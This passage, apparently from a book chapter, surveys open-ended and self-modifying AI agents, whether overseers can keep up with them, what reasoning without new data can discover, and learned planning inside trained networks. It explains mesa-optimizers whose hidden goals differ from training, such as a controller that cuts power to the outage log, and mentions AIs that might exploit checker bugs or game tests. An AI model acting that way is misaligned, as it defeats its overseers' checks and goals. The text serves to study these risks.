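Several recent AI systems are called "open-ended". Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one coding agent, a program built around a language model. The agent rewrote its own code to create a new version, but the language model stayed the same. The researchers' software tested each new version on programming problems and archived those that worked. Any archived version could be chosen as the parent of the next, though high scorers were more likely to be chosen. After 80 rounds, the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a search that always continued from the current best version would have abandoned that line.

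Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, went further and let the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes the changes. Their agents added a long-term memory and a tracker for past scores, which the starting program lacked. On one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the median test score rose from 0 to 0.71 over 100 rounds. Part of that gain was trivial, since the first agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. A more meaningful result came from a new subject, grading mathematics solutions, where agents that had evolved on other tasks produced much better graders within 50 rounds than the original agent could.

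*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes hyperagents as "fully open-ended". Zhang and colleagues are more cautious and write that their results do not establish unbounded improvement. The tasks and the evaluation stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Neither project measured how well an observer who has studied the early versions can predict the later ones, which is the quantity in the formal definition. The new memory suggests some novelty, but with a fixed set of tasks a plateau like AdA's seems likely. An observer could also have made the limited prediction that the score would go up, as with any directed search.

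Other projects relax these limits. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), the tasks evolve along with the models, so there is no fixed set of tasks to complete. But *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) reviews AI discovery systems and concludes that none of them fully poses its own problems.

An experiment with pictures came closer to search without any goal. Picbreeder was a website, open from 2008 to around 2016, where people bred images by picking the ones they liked from random variations, then published the results for others to continue. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with AI models that can interpret images. It gave the models a brief description of the site but no objective.

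The AI archive was less varied and less striking than the human one. One human line of images went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while a comparable AI line reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. The models scored 0.614 on a measure of visual variety, and the same setup making every choice at random scored 0.610. Removing the goal was therefore not enough to make these models inventive. Earle and colleagues say that building a credibly open-ended artificial system remains an open problem. No system described here has been shown to meet the definition for longer than AdA did.

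### Can an overseer keep up?

If a future system met the definition for years, the learnability condition means that an observer who studied it would get better at predicting it, so an attentive overseer should be able to follow it despite occasional surprises. But Hughes and colleagues add that if the system's products became too complex for people to understand, it would no longer be open-ended for human observers. That would change only how people classify the system, which would still be running and, they warn, might be unsafe.

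Learnability guarantees only that more study improves the prediction of a given product. The next product may still be harder to predict. Suppose the expected loss is the average number of mistakes an overseer makes about product T after studying t products, and that it equals T − t/2. Both conditions hold, but the overseer makes an average of 6 mistakes about the next product after studying 10 products and 51 after studying 100, even though it keeps learning.

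Even in the gentler example, the loss on the next product stays at 0.5 only if the overseer has studied every product so far. The definition counts products but doesn't account for the time needed to study them. Suppose the company's system makes ten inventions a day and its engineers need a day to understand one. After the first day, they have studied one invention and the system is about to make its eleventh, which is ten steps ahead of what they know. Their expected loss is 0.999, and every further day adds nine more inventions to the backlog. Wiener long ago raised this concern about machines that act faster than people can understand them, and Zhang and colleagues raise it about self-modifying systems, which they think could evolve far faster than humans can audit them.

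Memory sets another limit. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading increasingly advanced Wikipedia articles. At first each article makes later ones easier, but eventually the reader starts forgetting the earlier ones, and someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. From then on, studying more no longer reliably improves prediction.

The company could make its system wait until the engineers have understood each invention. In the gentler example, this would hold the loss at 0.5, but the company would get one invention a day instead of ten. Sheth and colleagues suggest a related budget that limits how much each product may differ from the one before, and they expect any such system to trade off speed, novelty and safety. They also propose AI overseers that learn alongside the system. The overseers could read much faster than the engineers, but the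 company would then need a way to predict the overseers.

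## What thinking can find without new observations

A system that searches internally, with or without a goal, works on the information it already has, so how much it can surprise its designers depends partly on how much anyone can learn by thinking alone. Philosophers often discuss this question using a thought experiment that Galileo published in 1638.

### Galileo's stones

Followers of Aristotle held that heavier bodies fall faster. Galileo supposed that a large stone falls at a speed of eight and a small one at four, and then imagined tying them together. If the Aristotelians were right, the small stone should slow the large one, so the pair should fall more slowly than eight. But the pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so it should also fall faster than eight. From this contradiction, which can be found without an experiment, Galileo concluded that all bodies fall at the same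 speed.

The philosopher John Norton holds that thought experiments are ordinary arguments with picturesque details. Their premises come from experience or assumption, and their conclusions add nothing that the premises did not already contain. Galileo's case needs only two premises: a body's falling speed depends only on its weight, and two bodies tied together never fall faster than the faster one or slower than the slower one. Two identical bricks fall equally fast, so they keep that speed when tied together. A third brick falls as fast as the pair, so tying it on doesn't change the speed either. Repeating this step shows that a thousand bricks tied together fall as fast as one.

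Both premises can fail. Two stacked paper coffee filters fall faster than one, because the stack weighs twice as much but meets about the same air resistance. Even in a vacuum, it is logically possible for iron to fall faster than wood. A block made of both would then fall at a speed in between, without contradiction. Physicists had to rule out this possibility by measurement. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that Newton used pendulums to show that all bodies fall alike to within one part in a thousand, and that Loránd Eötvös later improved the precision to one part in a billion.

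Another philosopher, James Robert Brown, thinks that in a few cases, including this one, the mind grasps a law of nature directly, as some people think mathematicians grasp facts about numbers. If Brown is right, a superintelligence might learn things about nature that do not follow from its data, and even designers who knew all the data could not predict the limits of its knowledge. But it is unclear how anyone could tell such an insight from a convincing mistake. The ancient Greek philosopher Archytas argued that the universe must be infinite, because a person at its edge could stretch out a staff beyond it. The argument sounds compelling but fails, because space could be finite and have no edge, like the surface of a ball but in three dimensions. The iron-and-wood world is also a problem for Brown, since measurements were needed to rule it out.

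Norton's view is more plausible, and it still leaves plenty of room for surprise. A conclusion can follow from the premises and yet be as hard to foresee as the factors of a large number such as RSA-896. Galileo published his argument against Aristotle's rule that heavier bodies fall faster nearly two thousand years after Aristotle proposed it.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks people overrate what a superintelligence could learn from existing knowledge. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he uses the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He criticizes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out protein folding in hours, orders some proteins by post and has advanced nanotechnology within days.

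Kelly argues that no intelligence could discover how the body ages by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, or work out how to make a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments. The missing facts have to come from new experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. A simulation of a cell can run faster than the cell, but people still have to test the simulation against real cells, which grow at their normal speed.

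The battery company would have the same problem. A battery that a village uses every night for ten years goes through 3,650 cycles. A laboratory that completes a cycle every two hours needs about ten months to run that many, while a simulation might need an afternoon. But some ageing depends on time rather than the number of cycles. And if the simulation leaves out an unknown chemical reaction, running it again will not reveal the reaction.

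Kelly goes too far when he writes that without a collider, even physicists a thousand times smarter would "know nothing new". DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes that nobody had measured. It still depended on experiments, since it learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, but those measurements contained far more than anyone had got out of them.

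His objection is also more about speed than predictability. He accepts that a superhuman AI would accelerate science and ask questions no human would ask, and he expects benefits "which we did not anticipate". He thinks slow experiments delay these surprises and give people time to see them coming.

### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes the opposite case in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, stars start to change brightness, one per second, and each change carries one bit of information. After a month and a half, humanity has about four million bits, which form a kind of picture. People in this world have an average IQ of 140 and ten years to think before the next picture begins. From the first few pictures they work out much of the physics of another universe, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

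Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. A superintelligence with a webcam, he writes, would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He accepts that data limit what anyone can deduce, since one more bit can be expected to rule out at most half the remaining possibilities. But twenty bits could be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits.

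A computational physicist who writes as titotal argues in a detailed rebuttal that the number of bits matters less than what they are about. A viewer learns almost nothing from a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on. Once 20 frames have shown that an apple falls with constant acceleration, a 21st adds very little.

Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but the attraction between two apples is too weak for a webcam to detect. Two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, each would move about a nanometre. (titotal gives a tenth of that because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

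The fall has many possible explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. In his theory, gravity also weakens with the square of the distance, but over a one-metre drop it changes by only about three parts in ten million. Choosing between Newton's theory and Einstein's requires even subtler evidence, such as a small drift in Mercury's orbit or the slight bending of starlight near the sun.

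titotal opens the rebuttal by asking readers how a superintelligence might deduce relativity from pictures of an apple and some grass, and reveals near the end that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newtonian gravity nor relativity. A system that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world in the pictures.

Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that titotal attacks a stronger claim than the story makes. In titotal's reading, the superintelligence would rate Newton's law as one of the most likely explanations and also give relativity a decent probability. In the story, relativity is only under consideration, perhaps behind Newton. This weaker claim is more plausible, because inventing a hypothesis does not require an observation that supports it. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry behind general relativity long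 before Einstein needed it. titotal mentions the weaker reading but replies that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations, and that what matters is whether the frames provide knowledge the system can use.

A real superintelligence would also have far more than three frames, as titotal agrees. It would probably have whole libraries, including the results of centuries of experiments. Even the people in the story have to make a major change to their theory after the third picture, and they later learn a great deal from the aliens' own physics papers. So Yudkowsky is probably right that a superintelligence could come up with the correct theory very early, and titotal is right that it could not know from frames of an apple that the theory was correct.

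### What more thinking cannot settle

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, makes titotal's point precise. For two hypotheses A and B, it says:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

The odds of A against B after seeing the data equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of how strongly A and B each predicted the data. Let A be the hypothesis that a planet pulls the apple down, and B that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. If both predict the same video, the ratio is 1, so a reasoner who starts with odds of 3 to 1 for the planet will still have those odds however many frames it sees. Philosophers call this underdetermination. A new observation, such as apples falling at very different heights, could help because the Earth's gravity is about 0.3% weaker ten kilometres up.

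The result assumes that the reasoner has already worked out what each hypothesis predicts and how plausible each was to begin with. Real reasoners often haven't, and then more thinking can change the odds. Astronomers had known about Mercury's drift for decades when Einstein announced on 18 November 1915 that his new equations predicted it. His calculation needed no new observations, but it was strong evidence for his theory. The battery company has to be sure that two theories of ageing make the same predictions about the published data before it concludes that the data cannot decide between them.

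Chaotic systems set another limit, because small errors in the starting measurements grow very quickly. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. If the error starts at e and the forecast is useless once it reaches L, the forecast lasts log₂(L/e) days. Measurements 1,000 times finer add about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measurements a million times finer add about 20 days. Adding a year would require measurements 2^365 times finer, a factor with 110 digits.

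More thinking might improve the weather model or the estimates drawn from old readings, but it cannot supply details of the starting weather that no instrument recorded. This limits the superintelligence as much as its designers, so if its plan depends on whether the sun shines on the village on a particular day three months from now, the outcome may surprise everyone, including the superintelligence.

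Some things about a chaotic system are still predictable. The company can estimate how many sunny days the village gets in a typical year even if it cannot forecast which days they will be. A system that keeps observing can also correct its course. Someone balancing a broom on one hand cannot say which way it will lean in a minute, but can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand.

### Where thinking is enough

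Mathematical proofs require no new measurements, because the axioms and definitions already determine what can be proved. AI systems made significant progress in mathematics in November 2026.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For instance, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error at that point cannot be more than about 550, and that similar limits hold for all larger numbers.

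Alpöge chose the general direction of the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, but no ordinary paper explaining the proof.

Four days later, OpenAI released solutions to two major problems in optimization. One concerns linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity under constraints that involve only sums and fixed multiples, such as the cheapest mix of battery ingredients that meets given limits on weight and capacity. Efficient methods have existed for decades, but Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of steps they need can grow when the prices and limits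 have more digits. OpenAI's algorithm is "strongly polynomial", which means that its number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints, and grows no faster than a fixed power of those numbers.

The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about many-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that if such a shape has n flat sides in d dimensions, a path of at most n − d edges joins any two corners. A cube has six sides in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its farthest corners were only 5% further apart than the limit. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, would work as a limit instead. OpenAI's proof shows that no polynomial limit holds for all such shapes.

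Nobody could have found this by looking at examples. Huiberts, relying on an AI for the figure, reports that the smallest shape in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with too many digits for anyone to write down. According to Huiberts, some experts expected the conjecture to be true and others expected it to be false, but most would not have bet either way. An open online collaboration started by the mathematician Gil Kalai had tried to settle it in 2010. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) adds that OpenAI also proved the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, the subject of a later collaboration of his.

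### Surprising but safe to believe

People can accept these results without having foreseen them because checking a proof is separate from finding it. Lean checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote the step or how many attempts failed before it.

People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people compiled the code. Sutherland found that all 175,187 of its modules compiled without errors and that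 the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The checking program could also contain a bug. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to, but the risk resembles the GenProg case of the deleted answer files. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran several different checkers, including two that come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false result. They also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

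OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture also has a Lean certificate, and Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the proofs in the batch are machine-checked. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the disproof took or how much its researchers guided the model, but nobody needs to know either to accept the result.

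This only makes it safe to accept an answer as true. A thief could use the correct prime factors of an encryption key.

Physics has some problems of the same kind. A team led by Yale researchers reviewed 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics tests and found only 12 genuine physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). After the team repaired the faulty questions, some scores rose to as much as 94%. But a test question usually relies on an accepted theory. Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) stresses that a new theory still needs an experiment, because Lean can check what follows from a set of equations but cannot test whether they describe nature.

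### Could an AI have found general relativity?

Einstein found general relativity with hardly any new data, so it is a good test of how far thought can go. In February 2026, Hassabis proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover the theory, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes the proposal and several related experiments. Hassabis calls his proposal the Einstein Test, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala). In the version in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), the knowledge stops at 1901 and the goal is Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity.

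Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes how little data Einstein had pointing to his theory. Newton's law was extremely accurate, and astronomers had blamed the drift in Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. An AI that only looked for patterns in observations would have had almost no error to correct. Einstein started instead from the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. Bayes' rule could not separate the planet from the spaceship because they look alike from inside. Einstein took this likeness to be a law of nature, which made it a clue for him.

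By 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had found equations very close to the final ones. They dropped them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak, and Einstein took two more years to return to the right approach. An error in reasoning caused the delay, not a missing observation, so a more careful thinker might have avoided it. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people learn less from their data than they could.

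Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions, but that such models are "structurally incapable" of coming up with the assumptions themselves. Later mathematical results make the second claim look less secure. In May, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some new abstractions, though he added that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature. The 1911 test also requires less than Zahavy's argument suggests, because Einstein had already written about acceleration and gravity in 1907, and a model trained on everything up to 1911 could read about his starting point.

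So far the attempts have mostly failed. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, but most of its answers only imitated the language of old physics books.

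These failures are weak evidence about larger systems. According to *GPT-1905*, Hla's later model has only 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from about 40 billion tokens, or fragments of text. *Introducing talkie* describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Both models are very small by current standards, and there may not be enough old text to train a much more capable one. The test therefore measures how well a system learns from limited text as well as how well it thinks.

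Success would be hard to interpret too. Nick Levine and his colleagues found that their 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, probably because some of its training documents were misdated. Hla's standard base model was also trained on some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, although Hla trained a cleaner version as well. If a model like these produced the equations of general relativity, researchers would first have to rule out that the equations were in its training data.

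Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from the orbits, but it came up with a different wrong law of gravity for each system. Newton's law would have explained all the orbits, so the model did not lack data.

### Which surprises this rules out

Suppose the battery system has textbooks and price lists but no laboratory or internet connection. If two theories fit every published test of an electrolyte but predict different behavior in its eighth year, the system cannot know whether a battery using that electrolyte will last ten years. It also cannot know tomorrow's lithium price or the weather on a particular day next spring. If it claims certainty about any of these, the engineers can discount the claim without following its reasoning, however intelligent the system is.

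A superintelligence could surprise its designers without any new data. It might find a much better algorithm for controlling a battery, a design made entirely of well-understood materials, or a pattern in measurements from 50 years ago. Old measurements of Mercury's orbit, for example, supported Einstein's new theory of gravity. The system might also propose a correct hypothesis that no chemist has thought of, even if it cannot yet know that the hypothesis is correct.

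If the company connects the system to a laboratory, each test result can make one theory more likely than another that was equally likely before. The system can then discover more with every experiment, at the pace the experiments allow.

The lack of a laboratory limits only what the system can know, and the system may still act on a guess. It might wrongly conclude that an electrolyte is safe and recommend it for a thousand villages. The engineers may not have foreseen that mistake, just as they may not have foreseen a discovery.

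## Side effects of the thinking itself

A system's thinking might also have consequences before it produces any answer. While the battery company waits for its recipe, the system could create a program with a goal of its own, simulate villagers in such detail that they suffer, or adopt a theory in which the system's goal no longer has a clear meaning. The company might find no sign of this in the finished recipe, even if it reads it carefully.

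### When a search finds a searcher

A battery needs a controller, a program that decides when to charge and when to supply power. Suppose the company's system tests thousands of controllers in simulated villages and keeps the one that provides the most hours of light. Most candidates follow fixed rules, such as charging whenever the sun shines. One instead predicts the next day's demand, compares several plans and carries out the best. If that controller is kept, the system's search has produced a program that runs its own search among plans.

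*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls such a program a mesa-optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through options for those that score well by a standard represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. In machine learning, the outer search is usually the training process, which adjusts a neural network's numbers to improve its score.

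The outer search scores a program on its results, which may not reveal the program's goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find the door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would score the same in training, but their behavior would differ in a maze with a blue door and some red objects. Likewise, the controller might aim to keep the outage log empty rather than the village lit, if the two always went together in the simulations. Designers can therefore be as unsure of the winning program's goal after a search with a fixed score as after an open-ended one.

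Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why an outer search might favour programs that search. Let P be the total effort available to the outer search, N the number of different situations the program must handle, and x the effort the program itself puts into each situation. Finding a program that can do this costs f(x). If every situation needs its own solution, the total effort that goes into each one is:

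(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and finding a program that can do 10 units of searching takes 200. With 10 situations, a program with fixed rules gets 1,000/10 = 100 units of effort per situation, and the searching program gets 800/10 + 10 = 90. With 1,000 situations, the fixed rules get 1 unit and the searching program gets 10.8. The two are equal at 20 situations, and the searching program gets more above that. The model's inventors concede that it makes questionable assumptions, but it explains why they expect searching programs in systems that must cope with the whole world and not in a program for tic-tac-toe, where simple rules give perfect play.

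More thinking can make such a program more dangerous even if its goal never changes. With a minute to plan, the controller may find only the obvious way to keep the log empty, which is to keep the lights on. With an hour, it may find that it can cut the power to the device that keeps the log. Hubinger and colleagues use the term suboptimality alignment for a program that behaves well only because of limits in its thinking. Tests with a short time limit would then be a poor guide to how the program behaves without one. A controller whose goal was to keep the lights on would get better at it with the extra time.

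Designers could favour fixed rules over planning by penalizing slow programs during the outer search. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this could backfire. If a searcher emerges anyway, the penalty favours one with a crude goal, because aiming for an empty log takes less computing than working out what keeps a village lit.

### Planning inside trained networks

In 2019 this was mostly theory. Researchers have since looked inside networks for planning that nobody programmed.

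The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the network's internal values and predict the move it should make after the opponent's reply. The classifier was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. They then replaced the values for the square where that later move would land with values from a slightly altered position. The average effect was large enough to cut a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%, so the network was using information about the later move to choose its first.

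A search compares alternatives, so looking ahead along a single line of play does not count as one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that a chess network also compares different lines. Corrupting the squares that mattered for one good line often made the network choose another. Traces of future moves extended to the seventh, counting both players' moves, but they were faint at that distance and varied greatly with the type of position. The network had also learned from the results of an explicit search, which may have pushed it unusually strongly toward looking ahead.

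The clearest case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Its designers gave it no model of the game to plan with. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers could read planned routes from the network's internal values and steer it by altering those plans. The plans appeared during training at the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computing time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the plan predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

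*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then worked out much of the network's method. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and prunes those that run into obstacles. The researchers conclude that mesa-optimizers which act in an environment exist, and that this one's internal standard differs from its training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the values the network assigns to routes ignore length. It usually takes the shorter route anyway, because shorter routes connect to the target first. The researchers used this knowledge to make it take the longer of two routes, which is a harmless version of the red-door problem.

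Language models write one word or word fragment at a time, but they sometimes plan ahead. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when Claude had to continue a poem after a line ending in "grab it", it represented the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the next line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looked for planning in five open models of the Qwen-3 family. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose correctly. When the researchers switched off its internal representation of the planned word, it did worse on the cases that required "an".

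Even that model rarely planned several words ahead. In rhyming couplets it often had the rhyme ready early but did not build the line toward it. *What's the plan?* (2026), which used different measures, reports evidence of planning for rhymes in 23 open models. Planning increased with size in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, and fourteen billion parameters is small by current standards, so the leading models may well plan more.

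A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that there is much danger. Chess and Sokoban reward planning far more than most tasks do, and the mismatch in the Sokoban network adds at most some extra steps. The studies are strong evidence that training can produce a planner nobody programmed, but the claim that such a planner's goal would lead to very bad results outside its tests still rests mainly on imagined cases such as the red doors.

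### People inside a simulation

To choose the size of the battery, the company's system has to predict how much power the villagers will use. It could extrapolate from old electricity bills, or it could model individual villagers, including what they want and what they do when the lights go out. Yudkowsky argued in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) that the most accurate model of a person might be detailed enough to be a person, though not necessarily the same one. A model that correctly predicts a person's answer to the question "Are you conscious?" would output "yes" for much the same reasons the person says it.

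Bostrom introduced the term "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for harm to minds that an AI simulates. Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives the example of an AI that tries to predict a man called Fred. It might run thousands or millions of models of him, including some of an unhappy Fred, and stop each one when new evidence counts against it. If a running model can be a person, the AI has made people suffer and then killed them while making an ordinary prediction.

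Reading the system's output before acting on it does not prevent this harm. According to the entry on mind crime on the discussion forum LessWrong, the catastrophe can occur without the AI affecting anything outside its box. The company might get an excellent battery and never learn what the prediction involved.

The argument assumes that the right computation is enough for experience, whatever machine carries it out. Supporters of this view often imagine replacing someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the cells did. The person's behaviour never changes, and it is hard to believe that experience would vanish at some particular chip.

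The philosopher John Searle objected that simulating pain need not hurt anybody, just as simulating a rainstorm gets nobody wet. Those who think a simulated mind could feel pain reply that a simulated calculator really does add, and that minds may be like calculators in this respect. Other opponents, who accept integrated information theory, hold that consciousness depends on the hardware's physical cause-and-effect structure, so an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness whatever program it ran. No experiment has settled the dispute. A simulated villager saying it is in pain cannot settle it either, because both sides expect a good simulation to say so.

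Even if computation can produce experience, predicting people may take far less computation than that. The company needs the village's total demand, which it can get from an average over a few hundred households without modelling anybody's inner life. Yudkowsky considered the related objection that a model full of abstractions would not be conscious. He replied that this would be very convenient but that nobody knows it, because an element marked "abstract" is still part of the running computation. His reply shows only that the risk is possible. Averages are probably enough for sizing a battery, but they would help much less if the system had to predict how one particular official would react to an offer nobody had made before.

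Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgment, including motives for choosing one thing over another. If so, a detailed model of a villager could raise both problems at once, because it might be a person and also a searcher with its own goal.

### A test that clears only nonpersons

Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard, the nonperson predicate, that would not require a full theory of consciousness. It is a test that examines a computation before the system runs it. His later wiki entry, *Nonperson predicate*, gives the two possible results as "Don't know" and "Definitely not a person". The test may return "Don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a computation that is a person.

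Suppose the system is about to run a million models, ten of which would be people. A test succeeds if it holds back all ten, even if it also holds back 99,990 harmless models and clears only 900,000. If it clears even one person, it has failed, even if it classifies the other 999,999 models correctly.

It is easy to write a test that never clears a person. The test can return "Don't know" every time, or clear only programs as simple as a table of sunrise times. It is harder to write one that also clears complicated programs that predict people well, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no such test. Butnaru, a commenter on LessWrong, pointed out that the test must not itself involve mind crime. This would rule out running a suspicious model to see whether it seems conscious.

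When a reader asked why the AI could not solve the problem itself, Yudkowsky answered that it would first have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. Designers could instead try to build an AI that does not model other minds at all, which LessWrong calls a "mindblind genie". The battery company might manage with such a system if the company supplied only figures for total demand. But the system could not then warn the company that villagers would hate the cooling fan's noise.

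If simulated people can suffer, this harm grows with the amount of thinking, and running twice as many equally detailed models of people for the same time doubles it. A larger computing budget also allows more detail, so a system that would otherwise have used crude models might start to run models that are people. None of this harm occurs if computation cannot produce experience.

### A goal whose terms disappear

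An AI's ontology is its account of what exists and what states those things can be in. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to an AI's goal when the AI replaces the ontology in which the goal was defined. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. Its new description of the world may not mention atoms, in which case it can't apply its old rule for scoring states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan.

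Much can depend on how the agent resolves it, as an older theory shows. In the eighteenth century, Benjamin Franklin explained electricity as a fluid and thought a positively charged body contained extra fluid. Suppose the battery system starts with this theory and aims to put as much electric fluid as possible into the battery. By thinking about the experiments in its textbooks, it then works out modern physics, which has electrons but no such fluid.

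If the system took "fluid" to mean electrons, it would design the heaviest battery it could, because charging a battery only moves electrons from one terminal to the other, and adding more would require more material. If it took "fluid" to mean surplus electric charge, it would charge up the casing like a rubbed balloon. If it took "fluid" to mean stored energy, it would charge the battery, which is what the company wanted. Each reading keeps part of the old idea, and the company could not tell from its own instruction which one the system would choose.

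de Blanc suggests a way to translate goals automatically. Let U be the rule that scores states in the old ontology, and let φ be a function that turns each state of the new ontology into a state of the old one, or into probabilities for several old states. The agent scores a new state by translating it with φ and then applying U. It chooses φ, along with a translation in the opposite direction, so that each model can imitate the other as closely as possible, both in what actions do and in what the agent observes.

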